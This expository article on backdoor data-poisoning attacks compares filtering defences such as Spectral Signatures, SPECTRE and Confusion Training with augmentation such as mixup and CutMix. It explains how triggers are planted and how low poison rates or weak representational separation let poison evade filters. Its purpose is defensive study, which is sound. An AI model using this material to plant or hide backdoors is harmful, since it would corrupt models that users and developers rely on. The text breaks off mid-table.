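# Recovering accuracy after a backdoor attack: removing suspicious training points versus augmenting the data

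## What a backdoor attack changes in a model, and what there is to recover

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model so that it works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer of the attacker's choosing whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In the attacks discussed here, the attacker only alters or inserts some of the training examples, and whoever trains on the data builds the backdoor without knowing it. This is possible in practice because developers often train on data scraped from the web or obtained from a third party.

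Two remedies work on the training data. Filtering removes the examples that look poisoned and trains on the rest. Augmentation trains on randomly altered or mixed versions of the examples to make the trigger harder for the model to learn. Comparing them requires knowing which kind of accuracy the backdoor reduced, because a competent attacker leaves the usual accuracy figure almost unchanged.

### A stop sign with a sticker

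The standard example of a backdoor attack is still the one in *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They took 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). They copied some of the stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each copy, and labelled the copies "speed limit". They then trained a sign detector on the originals and copies together.

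Training adjusts a network until its outputs match the labels. The doctored pictures have the shape and lettering of a stop sign but are labeled "speed limit", and only the yellow square distinguishes them from ordinary stop signs. The network can therefore reduce its error by letting the square override all other evidence. In one of their traffic-sign models, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last stage that picks out visual features) that became active only when the square was present.

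The backdoored model classified 90.3% of stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an unattacked model. The researchers then stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In this example, the yellow square is the trigger, "speed limit" is the target class (the label the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive), and each doctored picture is a poisoned sample. The poison rate is the fraction of the training set that is poisoned. Besides stickers, triggers can be faint patterns blended over an image, natural attributes such as a pair of glasses, or slight geometric warps (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*).

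The sticker attack is a dirty-label attack because the poisoned samples have the wrong label. A person checking the data could notice a stop sign labeled as a speed limit. In a clean-label attack, every label is correct. The attacker would put the yellow square on real speed-limit signs and rely on the model to learn the square as another feature of that class. This is harder because the sign already predicts the label, so the model relies less on the square. Some clean-label attackers therefore also distort the poisoned images, either with small calculated changes to the pixels or with an image generator.

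A clean-label attacker can use only images of the target class, so the size of that class caps the poison rate. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, that poisoning an entire class of CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, affects only 1% of the dataset. Readers therefore need to know whether a figure such as "10% poisoned" is a share of the target class or of the whole dataset. With ten classes of equal size, patching 10% of one class gives a poison rate of 1%.

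### Measuring the attack

Write *F* for the model, *x* for a test image with true label *y*, *T(x)* for the same image with the trigger added, and *t* for the target class. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, trigger-free test images that the model classifies correctly:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[F(x) = y]$$

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class:

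$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr[F(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t]$$

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) define both measures this way in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, and *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) also counts only images from non-target classes. The formula that Abbasi and colleagues give omits this restriction. The restriction matters when attack success rates are low. In a balanced test set of ten classes, a tenth of the images belong to the target class, so a perfect model with no backdoor would have an "attack success rate" of 10% if every image were counted, but zero if target-class images were excluded.

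A third measure, accuracy on triggered inputs, is the share of triggered test images that still receive their true label. For the comparison with attack success it has to run over the same images:

$$\text{accuracy on triggered inputs} = \Pr[F(T(x)) = y \mid y \neq t]$$

The literature has no settled name for this measure. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses "poisoned accuracy", while *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of attacks and defences, uses "robust accuracy".

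### Three losses

A typical backdoor attack reduces clean accuracy very little, so "recovering clean accuracy" is a slightly misleading name for the defender's task. The attacker has good reason to preserve that accuracy. Gu and colleagues imagine a customer who tests a model on their own images and rejects it if it falls below a required accuracy, so a model whose backdoor spoiled ordinary performance would never be deployed.

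Backdoor attacks can succeed while barely lowering clean accuracy. Qi and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common and fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. Without poisoned data, the network reached a clean accuracy of 94.1%. Under eleven different attacks, it reached between 93.0% and 94.0%, while the attack success rate ranged from 80.2% to 100%. A defence that fully reversed the largest drop in clean accuracy would therefore gain about one percentage point. A defence that itself lowered clean accuracy by two points would leave the owner with a model that does worse on ordinary images than it would with no defence.

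Accuracy can nonetheless be lost in three ways. One is very heavy poisoning of a single class. If the attacker patches every training image of a class, the model can recognise the class by the patch and learns little about the objects in it. In an experiment in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020), clean accuracy was 85% when the whole class was patched and 94% when a tenth of it was. This leaves clean accuracy to recover, but patching a whole class is conspicuous, which an attacker wants to avoid, so I would not take it as the normal case.

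The defence can also lower accuracy. When Qi and colleagues ran twelve defences on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, every one lowered clean accuracy, from 94.1% to between 82.9% and 93.7%. An owner who defends every dataset as a precaution therefore loses accuracy even when nobody has attacked. Most of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed do not discuss how the defence affects a clean model. Researchers sometimes set a limit in advance. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) tests a defence that prunes a network (deletes parts of it), and stops the pruning once clean accuracy has dropped by more than 5%, because a model pruned too far loses its usefulness along with its backdoor.

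Backdoor attacks reduce accuracy by far the most on triggered inputs. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues trained a backdoored model to assign any sign with a yellow square sticker to a randomly chosen wrong class. The model classified 86.4% of ordinary signs correctly, less than four points below the unattacked model, but its accuracy on signs with the sticker was 1.3%, compared with 82.0% for the unattacked model.

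The unattacked model had never learned to associate the sticker with anything, but its accuracy was still eight points lower on stickered signs (82.0%) than on clean ones, presumably because the sticker makes a sign somewhat harder to read. Full recovery on triggered inputs would therefore mean getting back to about 82%. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* makes the same comparison by running a clean model on the same triggered images as the backdoored one.

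### Why a low attack success rate is not enough

Most evaluations of defences report the attack success rate, but a low rate does not show that the model now classifies triggered images correctly. For images from outside the target class, the attack success rate and the accuracy on triggered inputs add up to at most 100%, because the model cannot give both the target label and the true label for the same image. The remainder is the share of triggered images that the model assigned to some other wrong class.

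Suppose a defence reduces the attack success rate to 2% on 1,000 triggered images. The model still assigns 20 of them to the target class, but it may classify all, half or none of the other 980 correctly. A useless detector that labelled every sign "warning" would have an attack success rate of zero for the target class "speed limit".

Clean accuracy would expose a failure that severe. On CIFAR-100, for example, Abad and colleagues found that some defences kept the success rate of Narcissus, a clean-label attack, low only by reducing clean accuracy to below 10%. Neither measure would reveal a subtler failure, in which a defence weakens the trigger so that the model no longer assigns triggered images to the target class but still misclassifies them. Clean accuracy would stay high because clean images carry no trigger, and the attack success rate would be low because it counts only triggered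 images assigned to the target class.

Wu and colleagues measured how far the sum falls short of 100% across many pairs of attack and defence, at a poison rate of 5%. The shortfall grew from CIFAR-10 (10 classes) to the German traffic-sign set GTSRB (43), then CIFAR-100 (100) and Tiny ImageNet (200), and they attributed this to the number of wrong classes available. That can explain only part of the shortfall on the last two datasets. Even without an attack, their network classifies just 71% of ordinary images correctly on CIFAR-100 and 58% on Tiny ImageNet, so it would misclassify many triggered images even if it had no backdoor. GTSRB is better evidence for their explanation, because the shortfall is larger there than on CIFAR-10 even though the network's accuracy without an attack is higher, at 98%.

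The choice of summary score can hide the same problem. One that Wu and colleagues report, the defence effectiveness rate, combines the fall in attack success with any fall in clean accuracy:

$$\frac{\max(0,\ \text{fall in attack success}) - \max(0,\ \text{fall in clean accuracy}) + 1}{2}$$

A defence can score a perfect 1 by cutting attack success from 100% to zero and leaving clean accuracy unchanged, even if it sends every triggered image to a wrong class other than the target. Wu and colleagues therefore add a second score, the robust improvement rate, which replaces the fall in attack success with the rise in accuracy on triggered inputs. On that score the same defence gets 0.5, the same as no defence at all.

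### What the defender controls

In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker both poisoned the data and trained the model, as a dishonest contractor might. Cleaning or augmenting the data does not help a customer who receives such a model. Both remedies assume that the attacker acts once, before training, and has no control afterwards. In Qi and colleagues' version of this assumption, the attacker may alter up to half of the training set and may know the network's design, the training procedure and the possible defences, but cannot interfere with the training or with the system in use. An adaptive attacker uses that knowledge to design the poison against a particular defence.

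The defender holds the dataset and can inspect it, change it and train as many models on it as their resources allow. They do not know whether it contains any poison, so they have no known trigger or target class to look for. They can therefore measure clean accuracy on held-out images, but not the attack success rate or the accuracy on triggered inputs. Those two figures come from experiments in which researchers act as both attacker and defender.

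Some defences also need a reserved clean set, which is a small collection of examples that the defender trusts. For CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues use between 250 and 2,000 images (0.5% to 4% of the training set). This is too few to train an accurate model, but enough for a detection method to use as a reference for clean data. The defender might build the set by taking and labelling photographs.

Filtering usually starts with a backdoored model trained on the suspect data. The defender examines how that model processes each training example, often using its internal representation, the list of numbers the network computes from an image just before assigning a class. Among images labeled as the target class, the model recognizes clean ones by the features of the object and poisoned ones by the trigger, so their representations may form separate clusters. A decision rule marks one cluster as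 suspect, and the defender deletes it and trains a new model on the remaining data.

Such a filter can wrongly remove a clean example (a false positive) or miss a poisoned one (a false negative). Its true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples it removes, and its false positive rate is the share of clean examples it removes. Because clean examples vastly outnumber poisoned ones, a filter with a small false positive rate can still remove many of them. With 50,000 images and a poison rate of 1%, a filter with a true positive rate of 96% and a false positive rate of 2% removes 480 poisoned images and 990 clean ones.

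Augmentation leaves all the poisoned samples in the training set, and the defender never has to decide which they are. Developers have long flipped and cropped training images at random to make models more accurate. The methods used against backdoors alter the images more heavily. Mixup averages two randomly chosen images pixel by pixel and averages their labels in the same proportion, so a blend of 70% truck and 30% deer is labelled "70% truck, 30% deer". Cutout blanks a random rectangle. CutMix fills the rectangle with the corresponding piece of another image and divides the label according to area. These methods are meant to disrupt the pattern the attacker depends on, a trigger that always appears whole and with the same label. CutMix, for example, may cut a trigger patch in two or copy it onto a picture of something else.

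## The case for removing suspected training points

Once the poisoned samples are gone, the owner of a dataset can use the rest to train any model with any algorithm. Qi and colleagues give this as a main reason to filter. The owner might use a small network such as ResNet-18 to find the poisoned samples, delete them, and then train a much larger network with a different design. Many other defences change the training procedure instead, so the owner has to keep using that procedure, and often the kind of network its designers tuned it for.

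Deletion also protects people who use the data later. If the owner relies on augmentation alone, the poisoned points stay in the files, and a colleague who trains on them with lighter augmentation may end up with a backdoored model.

The owner can also inspect what the filter has found. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, repeated the stop-sign attack and made a mosaic of the images that their filter had grouped together under the label "speed limit". It showed stop signs with Post-it notes. They also poisoned a set of film reviews by adding the made-up word "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelling them negative. When they listed the typical words of the suspect group, the made-up word was at the top, along with "good" and "fun", which are unexpected in negative reviews. Such a list shows the owner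 the trigger and the target class, and the owner can then ask where the samples came from.

This argument depends on a filter being able to find the poisoned images. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) give a reason to expect that it can. A backdoor works only if the trigger strongly influences the network's decision. Training strengthens any signal that predicts the label, and the trigger predicts it almost perfectly, so the network's internal representation separates the poisoned images from clean images of the same class. To evade the filter, an attacker needs a trigger strong enough to override the object in the picture but too weak to cause this separation.

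Early experiments supported this argument. Chen and colleagues poisoned MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tried to split each class into clean and poisoned images. They sorted 58.6% of the images correctly using the raw pixels and 99.97% using the activations of the network's last hidden layer.

### Spectral Signatures

Tran and colleagues' filter begins with ordinary training on the suspect data. The defender then takes one class at a time and records the representation $r_i$ of each of its images at one of the network's later layers. The next step is to subtract the class mean $\bar r$ from every representation and find the direction $v$ along which the centred representations vary most. (In matrix terms, $v$ is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred representations.) Each image gets an outlier score, its squared distance from the mean along that direction:

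$$\tau_i = \big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

A defender who expects at most $b$ poisoned images removes the $1.5b$ highest-scoring images from each class, because they do not know which class the attacker has targeted. They then train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

Suppose the network represented each image by only two numbers. Eight clean images of one class lie at (0, 3), (0, −3), (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2), (−1, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and two poisoned images lie at (5, 1) and (5, −1). The mean of all ten is (1, 0). The squared horizontal distances from the mean add up to 52, and the squared vertical distances add up to 36. Because the points are also symmetric about the horizontal axis, the direction of greatest variation is horizontal. Each image's score is its squared distance from the mean in that direction. The poisoned images are each four units away and score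 16, while the next highest score is 9, for the clean image at (−2, 0). A defender who expects two poisoned images removes the three with the highest scores, which are both poisoned images and that clean one.

The eight clean images on their own vary more vertically than horizontally, so the poison itself has turned $v$ towards the horizontal. In general, let $p$ be the share of the class that is poisoned, $\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_W$ the covariance matrices of the clean and poisoned representations (their variances in all directions), and $\Delta$ the difference between the two group means. The covariance of the mixture is

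$$\Sigma = (1-p)\,\Sigma_D + p\,\Sigma_W + p(1-p)\,\Delta\Delta^\top$$

The last term is the spectral signature. It adds variance only along the line joining the two means. In the example, it raises the horizontal variance from 1.2 to 5.2, above the vertical variance of 3.6.

Tran and colleagues prove that removing the highest scores separates the two groups almost perfectly if

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{p}$$

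where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. With a tenth of the class poisoned, the means must lie about 7.7σ apart, and with a hundredth, about 24.5σ. These distances are sufficient but not necessary. The example above falls well short of the condition and the filter still works, and the proof makes no attempt at the smallest possible constant. The dependence on $p$ matters more: the rarer the poison, the farther it must lie from the clean images before the theorem guarantees that the filter will find it.

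The experiments show the same dependence. Tran and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 with triggers as small as a single coloured pixel. In their main selection of results, the filter missed 0 to 7 poisoned images when there were 500, but up to 57 when there were 250. The signature was large where the filter succeeded. When they added poisoned cars to the class "cat", the length of the mean representation barely changed, from 89.4 to 89.7, while the largest singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884. After the suspected images were removed, triggered images fooled the retrained networks about as rarely as they fooled a network trained only on clean data.

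Tran and colleagues tested whether variety within a class could hide the signature by merging cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and running attacks into and out of it. The filter missed at most six poisoned images in any run. Training did not require the network to distinguish cats from dogs once they shared a label, which may explain why the merger did so little harm.

Researchers still build on the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the same steps to models of program code. Every attack configuration in the study had a 100% attack success rate, even at a poison rate of 1%.

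### Activation Clustering

Chen and colleagues also work class by class on a network trained on the suspect data, but they look for a second group of images rather than a direction. They compress the last hidden layer's activations to ten numbers per image with independent component analysis, which separates data into statistically independent parts. They then use k-means, a standard grouping method, to divide the images into two clusters.

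K-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender needs a rule to decide whether either cluster is suspect. Chen and colleagues tried three such rules.

The most reliable rule in their tests needs a second round of training. The defender trains a new network without one of the clusters, then uses it to classify the images in that cluster. The new network gives clean images the same label they have in the training data. But it has never seen the trigger with the target label, so it classifies a stop sign with a sticker as a stop sign. The defender divides the number of images that keep their training label by the number that receive the most common other label, and treats the cluster as poisoned if the result is below 1. The poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and the clean ones at least 3.5, so any threshold between those values would have separated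 them.

Comparing cluster sizes takes less computation. Clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, 70 to 30 at most, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15. The third rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters describe the data. It was less dependable because one poisoned class scored 0.09, lower than some clean classes, which scored 0.11.

With the first rule, the filter separated clean from poisoned samples perfectly on the traffic signs and the film reviews. It also worked on mixed classes, such as one that combined the digits 7, 8 and 9. But the attacker poisoned 10% to 33% of a class, so the second cluster was large. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that clean and poisoned representations separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10.

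### SPECTRE

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) reports that a backdoor can work with too few poisoned images for Spectral Signatures to detect it. With a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, the attack began to take effect at around 64 poisoned images, but Spectral Signatures needed more than about 256 to find it. With 125 poisoned images, the attack success rate was 63%.

The filter fails in the two-dimensional example if the poisoned images are at (3, ±1) instead of (5, ±1). The horizontal sum of squares falls to 26.4 and the vertical sum stays at 36, so $v$ is now vertical. Each poisoned image scores 1, and the three highest scores all belong to clean images, so the filter deletes those and keeps the poison. The clean images vary most along $v$, but the poison lies in a different direction. Hayase and colleagues found that this was common in real data.

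Their remedy is to whiten the representations, which means rescaling them so that the clean images vary equally in every direction. In the example, the clean images have a variance of 1.5 horizontally and 4.25 vertically. Dividing each squared distance by the variance in that direction makes the horizontal gap stand out again:

| Images | Score, poison at (5, ±1) | Score, poison at (3, ±1) | Score, poison at (3, ±1), whitened |
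|---|---|---|---|
| clean (0, ±3) | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| clean (1, ±2) | 0 | 4 | 0.67 |
| clean (−1, ±2) | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| clean (2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2.67 |
| clean (−2, 0) | 9 | 0 | 2.67 |
| poisoned | 16 | 1 | 6 |

The last column assumes that the defender knows the mean and covariance of the clean images, but in practice the defender must estimate these from a class that includes the poison. Hayase and colleagues use a robust estimator, which is designed to recover the clean covariance even when some of the data are corrupt. Whitening with the covariance of the whole class would erase part of the signal, because it would equalise every direction, including the one that the poison has stretched. The robust estimator's guarantee holds for clean data that follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.

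The choice of estimator made a large difference. With 250 one-pixel samples in the data, the scoring method found 131 of them without whitening, 203 after whitening with the ordinary covariance and 249 with the robust one. With 125 samples, it found 0, 51 and 124.

The number of images the robust estimator needs grows with the square of the representations' dimension. The representations have 4,096 dimensions and each class has only 5,000 images, far too few, so the defender first reduces the representations to $k$ dimensions. If $k$ is too small, the direction that separates the poison may be lost, and if it is too large, the estimate becomes unreliable. Fixing $k$ at 100 found 86.8% of the poison on average but only 4% in the worst case. Hayase and colleagues instead try many values and keep the one that gives the images the highest average outlier score after whitening. This raised the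 average to 98.2% and the worst case to 87.1%. Running the same search across classes identifies the target class, so the defender can remove images from that class only. It picked the right class in every experiment where the attack succeeded more than 33% of the time without a defence.

The score itself is also new. Write $h_i$ for a whitened representation, $\tilde\Sigma$ for the covariance of the whitened data and $I$ for the identity matrix. Then

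$$\tau_i = \frac{h_i^\top Q\,h_i}{\operatorname{tr} Q}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert - 1}\right)$$

The parameter α sets how heavily the score weights the directions with the most variance. At α = 0 all directions count equally, so the score depends only on the distance from the centre. As α grows, the score approaches the squared distance along the top direction alone, as in Spectral Signatures. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4. Against 500 one-pixel samples, the top direction alone missed 118 and the score at α = 4 missed none. When the attacker divided about 62 samples among three pixels, distance alone missed 22 and the score at α = 4 missed 5.

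### Confusion Training

Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering and SPECTRE all train a network normally and then look for differences between clean and poisoned images. Qi and colleagues object that this lets the attacker control how large those differences are. The defender controls the training and can train a network solely to expose the poison, even if that network is useless as a classifier. Their method, Confusion Training, aims to produce a network that can no longer recognize a horse or a ship but still responds to the trigger.

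It starts from the backdoored network and a reserved clean set. At each step the defender draws one batch of images from the suspect data, with the labels they came with, and one batch from the reserved clean set, with random wrong labels. The network trains on both at once, with the weighted loss

$$\frac{\ell(\text{suspect batch}) + (\lambda-1)\,\ell(\text{mislabelled batch})}{\lambda}$$

where $\ell$ is the usual training error and $\lambda - 1$ is greater than 1, so that the mislabelled images count for more. A trusted picture of a horse might have the label "ship" at one step and "frog" at a later one. No rule about horses can fit such labels, and the network loses its ability to recognise ordinary horses. But no trusted image contains the trigger, so nothing in the mislabelled batches contradicts the rule that links the trigger to the target class.

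The defender then runs all the suspect data through this network and flags every image whose label the network still predicts correctly. A correct prediction here suggests that the network is relying on the trigger.

Several details keep the method from failing. The wrong labels change at every step, because the network could memorise fixed ones and fit the suspect data as well, and the method would then flag everything. The random labels never include the true one, because a network guessing at random among ten classes would match a tenth of the clean labels by chance, and training it away from the true labels lowers that share. The defender repeats the procedure, each time setting aside the images with the highest loss, so that poison makes up a growing share of the remaining pool and the trigger rule becomes easier to fit. Finally, a statistical test on the representations identifies the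 likely target classes, and the defender removes images only from those.

Qi and colleagues support the general approach with a short proof. For a given limit on false positives, a defender who can choose the training procedure as well as the filter can catch at least as much poison as one who must rely on ordinary training, because ordinary training is one of the available choices. Evidence that Confusion Training is a good choice has to come from experiments.

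### Detection rates on three attacks

Qi and colleagues ran all four filters on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over three runs. For each attack, they tried to pick the lowest poison rate that still worked, since an attacker would prefer to alter few images and rare poison is harder to find. BadNet is the patch attack from the stop-sign example. Blend lays a faint second image over the whole picture, and WaNet warps each picture slightly and in a different way. Each cell gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate, in per cent.

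| Attack | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100 / 4.2 | 100 / 2.5 | 100 / 2.0 | 100 / 1.0 |
| Blend | 91.8 / 4.2 | 65.6 / 3.6 | 100 / 2.0 | 100 / 1.6 |
| WaNet | 87.2 / 48.0 | 94.8 / 3.8 | 88.7 / 22.7 | 96.5 / 0.3 |
| No poison | – / 15.0 | – / 3.5 | – / 7.5 | – / 2.2 |

All four filters found every BadNet sample, so that attack is a weak test of a filter. STRIP, an older method, blends each image with others and checks whether the network's prediction stays unusually stable. It also caught every BadNet sample, but only 14.0% of the Blend samples and 4.3% of the WaNet samples.

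Activation Clustering's results on Blend varied widely around their average, with a standard deviation of 46 points over the three runs. This means that the filter caught most of the poison in some runs and very little in at least one. An owner who runs it once cannot tell which result they got.

Spectral Signatures produces false positives mainly because of its removal rule. At a poison rate of 0.3%, or 150 images, the rule removes 225 images from each of the ten classes. At least 2,100 of these 2,250 images must be clean, which is 4.2% of the clean images, the figure in the first two rows. The rule removes more clean images when an attack needs more poison. In the WaNet experiment, it discarded nearly half of the clean data and caught 87.2% of the poison. Confusion Training caught more of the poison and discarded 0.3% of the clean data.

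These results favour Confusion Training, but its designers ran the comparison and gave it 2,000 trusted images, whereas Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering use none.

### What a filter needs to know beforehand

Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE each remove 1.5 times the number of poisoned images the defender expects, so the defender has to estimate that number. If the estimate is far too low, poisoned images stay in the data, and if it is too high, the defender removes clean ones. The 15.0% of clean images that Spectral Signatures removed from unpoisoned CIFAR-10 is what the rule produces when the defender wrongly expects 500 poisoned images in a class of 5,000. Activation Clustering does not need this estimate if the defender uses the retraining rule. Its cluster-size rule requires an upper limit on the poisoned share of a class, and its silhouette rule assumes that share is less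 than half.

All three of these methods also assume that ordinary training separates the clean representations from the poisoned ones, but an attack can succeed without much separation. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Spectral Signatures found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, even though the researchers told it which class to search. Results also depend on the dataset. On the traffic-sign set GTSRB, Qi and colleagues found that SPECTRE caught 98.7% of the Blend samples, but neither it nor Activation Clustering caught any of the WaNet samples. Spectral Signatures caught 54.0% of the WaNet samples but discarded 49.7% of the clean images, which is little better than deleting half the data at random. Confusion Training caught 99.6% of them with a false positive rate of 0.6%.

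Confusion Training depends less on natural separation, but it needs the reserved clean set. The size of that set matters more than whether its images are labelled, because the backdoored network classifies ordinary images well enough to supply labels. When Qi and colleagues cut the set on CIFAR-10 from 2,000 images to 250, the filter still caught all the BadNet and Blend samples and 95.6% of the WaNet samples, but the false positive rate rose to 14.4% for BadNet, 19.3% for Blend and 10.8% for WaNet. A small set represents the clean data less well, so the network still recognises some ordinary images, and the filter flags those as poison. The method also depends on the network used for detection. It was stable with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121, which Qi and colleagues attribute to those networks being harder to train.

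A reserved clean set is useful only if it is clean. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested a detector that looks for unusual patterns in image frequencies and relies on 100 trusted CIFAR-10 images. The detector caught 99.95% of BadNet samples when all 100 images were clean, but only 3.11% when one was poisoned. The paper did not run this test on Confusion Training, which may have a different tolerance. Contamination is still a concern there, because a triggered image in the trusted set would carry random wrong labels during training and so weaken the rule that the method has to preserve.

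An owner whose data all come from the web has to pick trusted images out of the suspect data, and inspecting them by eye is not reliable enough. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 professional data labellers and gave each of them 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of them poisoned. The labellers missed 10.8% of the poisoned images with wrong labels and most of those with correct labels, and they rejected 9.1% of the clean images. Existing automatic methods were also unreliable. In one BadNet test, two methods that preferred images close to the class average selected a slightly smaller share of clean images than the 66.7% expected from choosing at random within the target class.

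### Selecting clean images with Meta-Sift

Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, looks for images that are almost certainly clean. This is easier than finding every poisoned image. Many defences need only a clean set smaller than 1% of the data, so the method can skip every doubtful image.

The method relies on the fact that a network trained only on clean images will do badly on poisoned ones. If it has learned trucks and deer from clean pictures, it will classify a truck with a trigger as a truck, and the attacker's label "deer" will count as a large error. Meta-Sift therefore looks for the split of the data that makes this error as large as possible. Write $B$ for the part used for training, $z$ for an example with its label, and $L$ for the error of a network with parameters θ:

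$$\max_B \sum_{z\notin B} L(\theta^*(B), z), \qquad \theta^*(B) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{z\in B} L(\theta, z)$$

$B$ must contain the same number of images from each class and at least half of the data. The second condition makes $B$ the clean part, assuming less than half of the data are poisoned.

Finding the best split exactly would mean training a network on every possible subset. Zeng and colleagues instead give each image a weight between 0 and 1. A small second network assigns each weight from the image's current error, and the method adjusts that network so that images with low weights have large errors. The method repeats this from several random starts, applies small random changes to the images, combines the resulting weights and selects the highest-weighted images from each class. Zeng and colleagues tested it on four datasets under twelve attack settings and report that it selected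 sets with no poisoned images under a wide range of attacks.

Meta-Sift selects too small a set to train an accurate model, so it does not replace the other filters. Qi and colleagues name it as a possible source of the trusted images that Confusion Training needs. An owner who combined the two would need no outside data, but would still have to assume that less than half of the dataset is poisoned and that a network trained on clean images predicts the poisoned ones poorly. The second assumption is safest for dirty-label attacks, because the wrong label itself produces the error.

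## The case for adding variation to the training data

Filtering can go wrong if the owner misjudges how much of the data is poisoned or relies on a supposedly clean set that is contaminated. Augmentation avoids both risks because the owner applies the same random procedure to every image during training, without setting a threshold or discarding clean examples.

Many owners would use these methods even if nobody attacked them. *CutMix* (2019) reports accuracy gains of 2.28 percentage points on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 1.98 points on CIFAR, with no extra computation. *mixup* (2017) reports minimal overhead. By contrast, all twelve defences that Qi and colleagues ran on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy. An owner who does not know whether a dataset contains poison therefore risks little by augmenting it as a precaution.

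Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) suggest in *DP-InstaHide* that this might also stop an attack, because a backdoor depends on a small number of altered images and mixing those with other images should dilute their effect. If 1% of the images are poisoned, a poisoned image mixed with a random partner will get a clean one 99 times in 100. The clean image adds its own objects and label, so the trigger no longer appears with the target label alone. How much this helps depends on how the method combines the two images.

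### Mixup, cutout, CutMix and MaxUp

Write $x_i$ for an image and $y_i$ for its label, expressed as a list with a 1 for the right class and a 0 for every other. For $k$ random examples and weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1, mixup produces

$$\hat x = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i x_i, \qquad \hat y = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i y_i$$

The usual version mixes two images and draws new weights each time. A stronger version mixes four.

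Mixup makes the network's output change gradually between training images. A backdoor needs an abrupt change, because two nearly identical images, one with the trigger and one without, must receive different labels. Borgnia and colleagues (2020) expected mixup to smooth away the small regions of input space where an attacker causes the network to give the wrong label.

Cutout and CutMix use a mask $M$ of the same size as the image. The mask is 0 inside a randomly placed box and 1 everywhere else. Cutout leaves the label unchanged:

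$$\tilde x = M \odot x_i, \qquad \tilde y = y_i$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. CutMix adds the missing region from a second image:

$$\tilde x = M \odot x_i + (1-M)\odot x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j$$

The share λ is random. In an image of width $w$ and height $h$, the box measures $w\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ by $h\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, so it covers a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the image's area.

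MaxUp is a way of choosing among altered images, and it works with any of these methods. The defender makes $m$ altered copies $\tilde x_{i,1}, \dots, \tilde x_{i,m}$ of each image and trains on the copy that gives the largest error $L$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\max_{j} L(\tilde x_{i,j}, \theta)\Big]$$

where θ stands for the network's parameters. Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *MaxUp*, introduced it to improve ordinary accuracy, and it raised the best ImageNet result without extra data from 85.5% to 85.8%. They also showed that with random noise as the alteration, MaxUp acts like a penalty on sharp changes in the network's output.

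Borgnia and colleagues combine MaxUp with four cutout copies of each image. If a box hides the trigger in one copy, a network that relies on the trigger will do worst on that copy, and MaxUp will select it for training. This helps the defender in a clean-label attack, because the copy shows the object with its correct label. In a dirty-label attack, however, the copy shows an ordinary picture with the wrong label, so training on it introduces a labelling error.

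### Why CutMix breaks up a patch and mixup may not

Borgnia and colleagues explain the difference between CutMix and mixup only informally, but a small example derived from the formulas makes it precise. Suppose an attacker wants the model to label triggered images "truck" and puts a small patch on every truck in the training set, leaving the labels correct. Training then mixes a patched truck with a clean deer.

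In mixup, a pixel with value $p$ in the patch and value $d$ in the deer becomes $\lambda p + (1-\lambda)d$. This differs from the deer's pixel by $\lambda(p-d)$, so the patch appears at a fraction $\lambda$ of its full strength. The truck's share of the label is also $\lambda$. In CutMix, the patch usually either stays at full strength or disappears, and the truck's share of the label equals its share of the image area. The table shows both methods with a truck share of three quarters and of one quarter.

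| Mixture of a patched truck and a clean deer | Strength of the trigger | Truck's share of the label |
|---|---|---|
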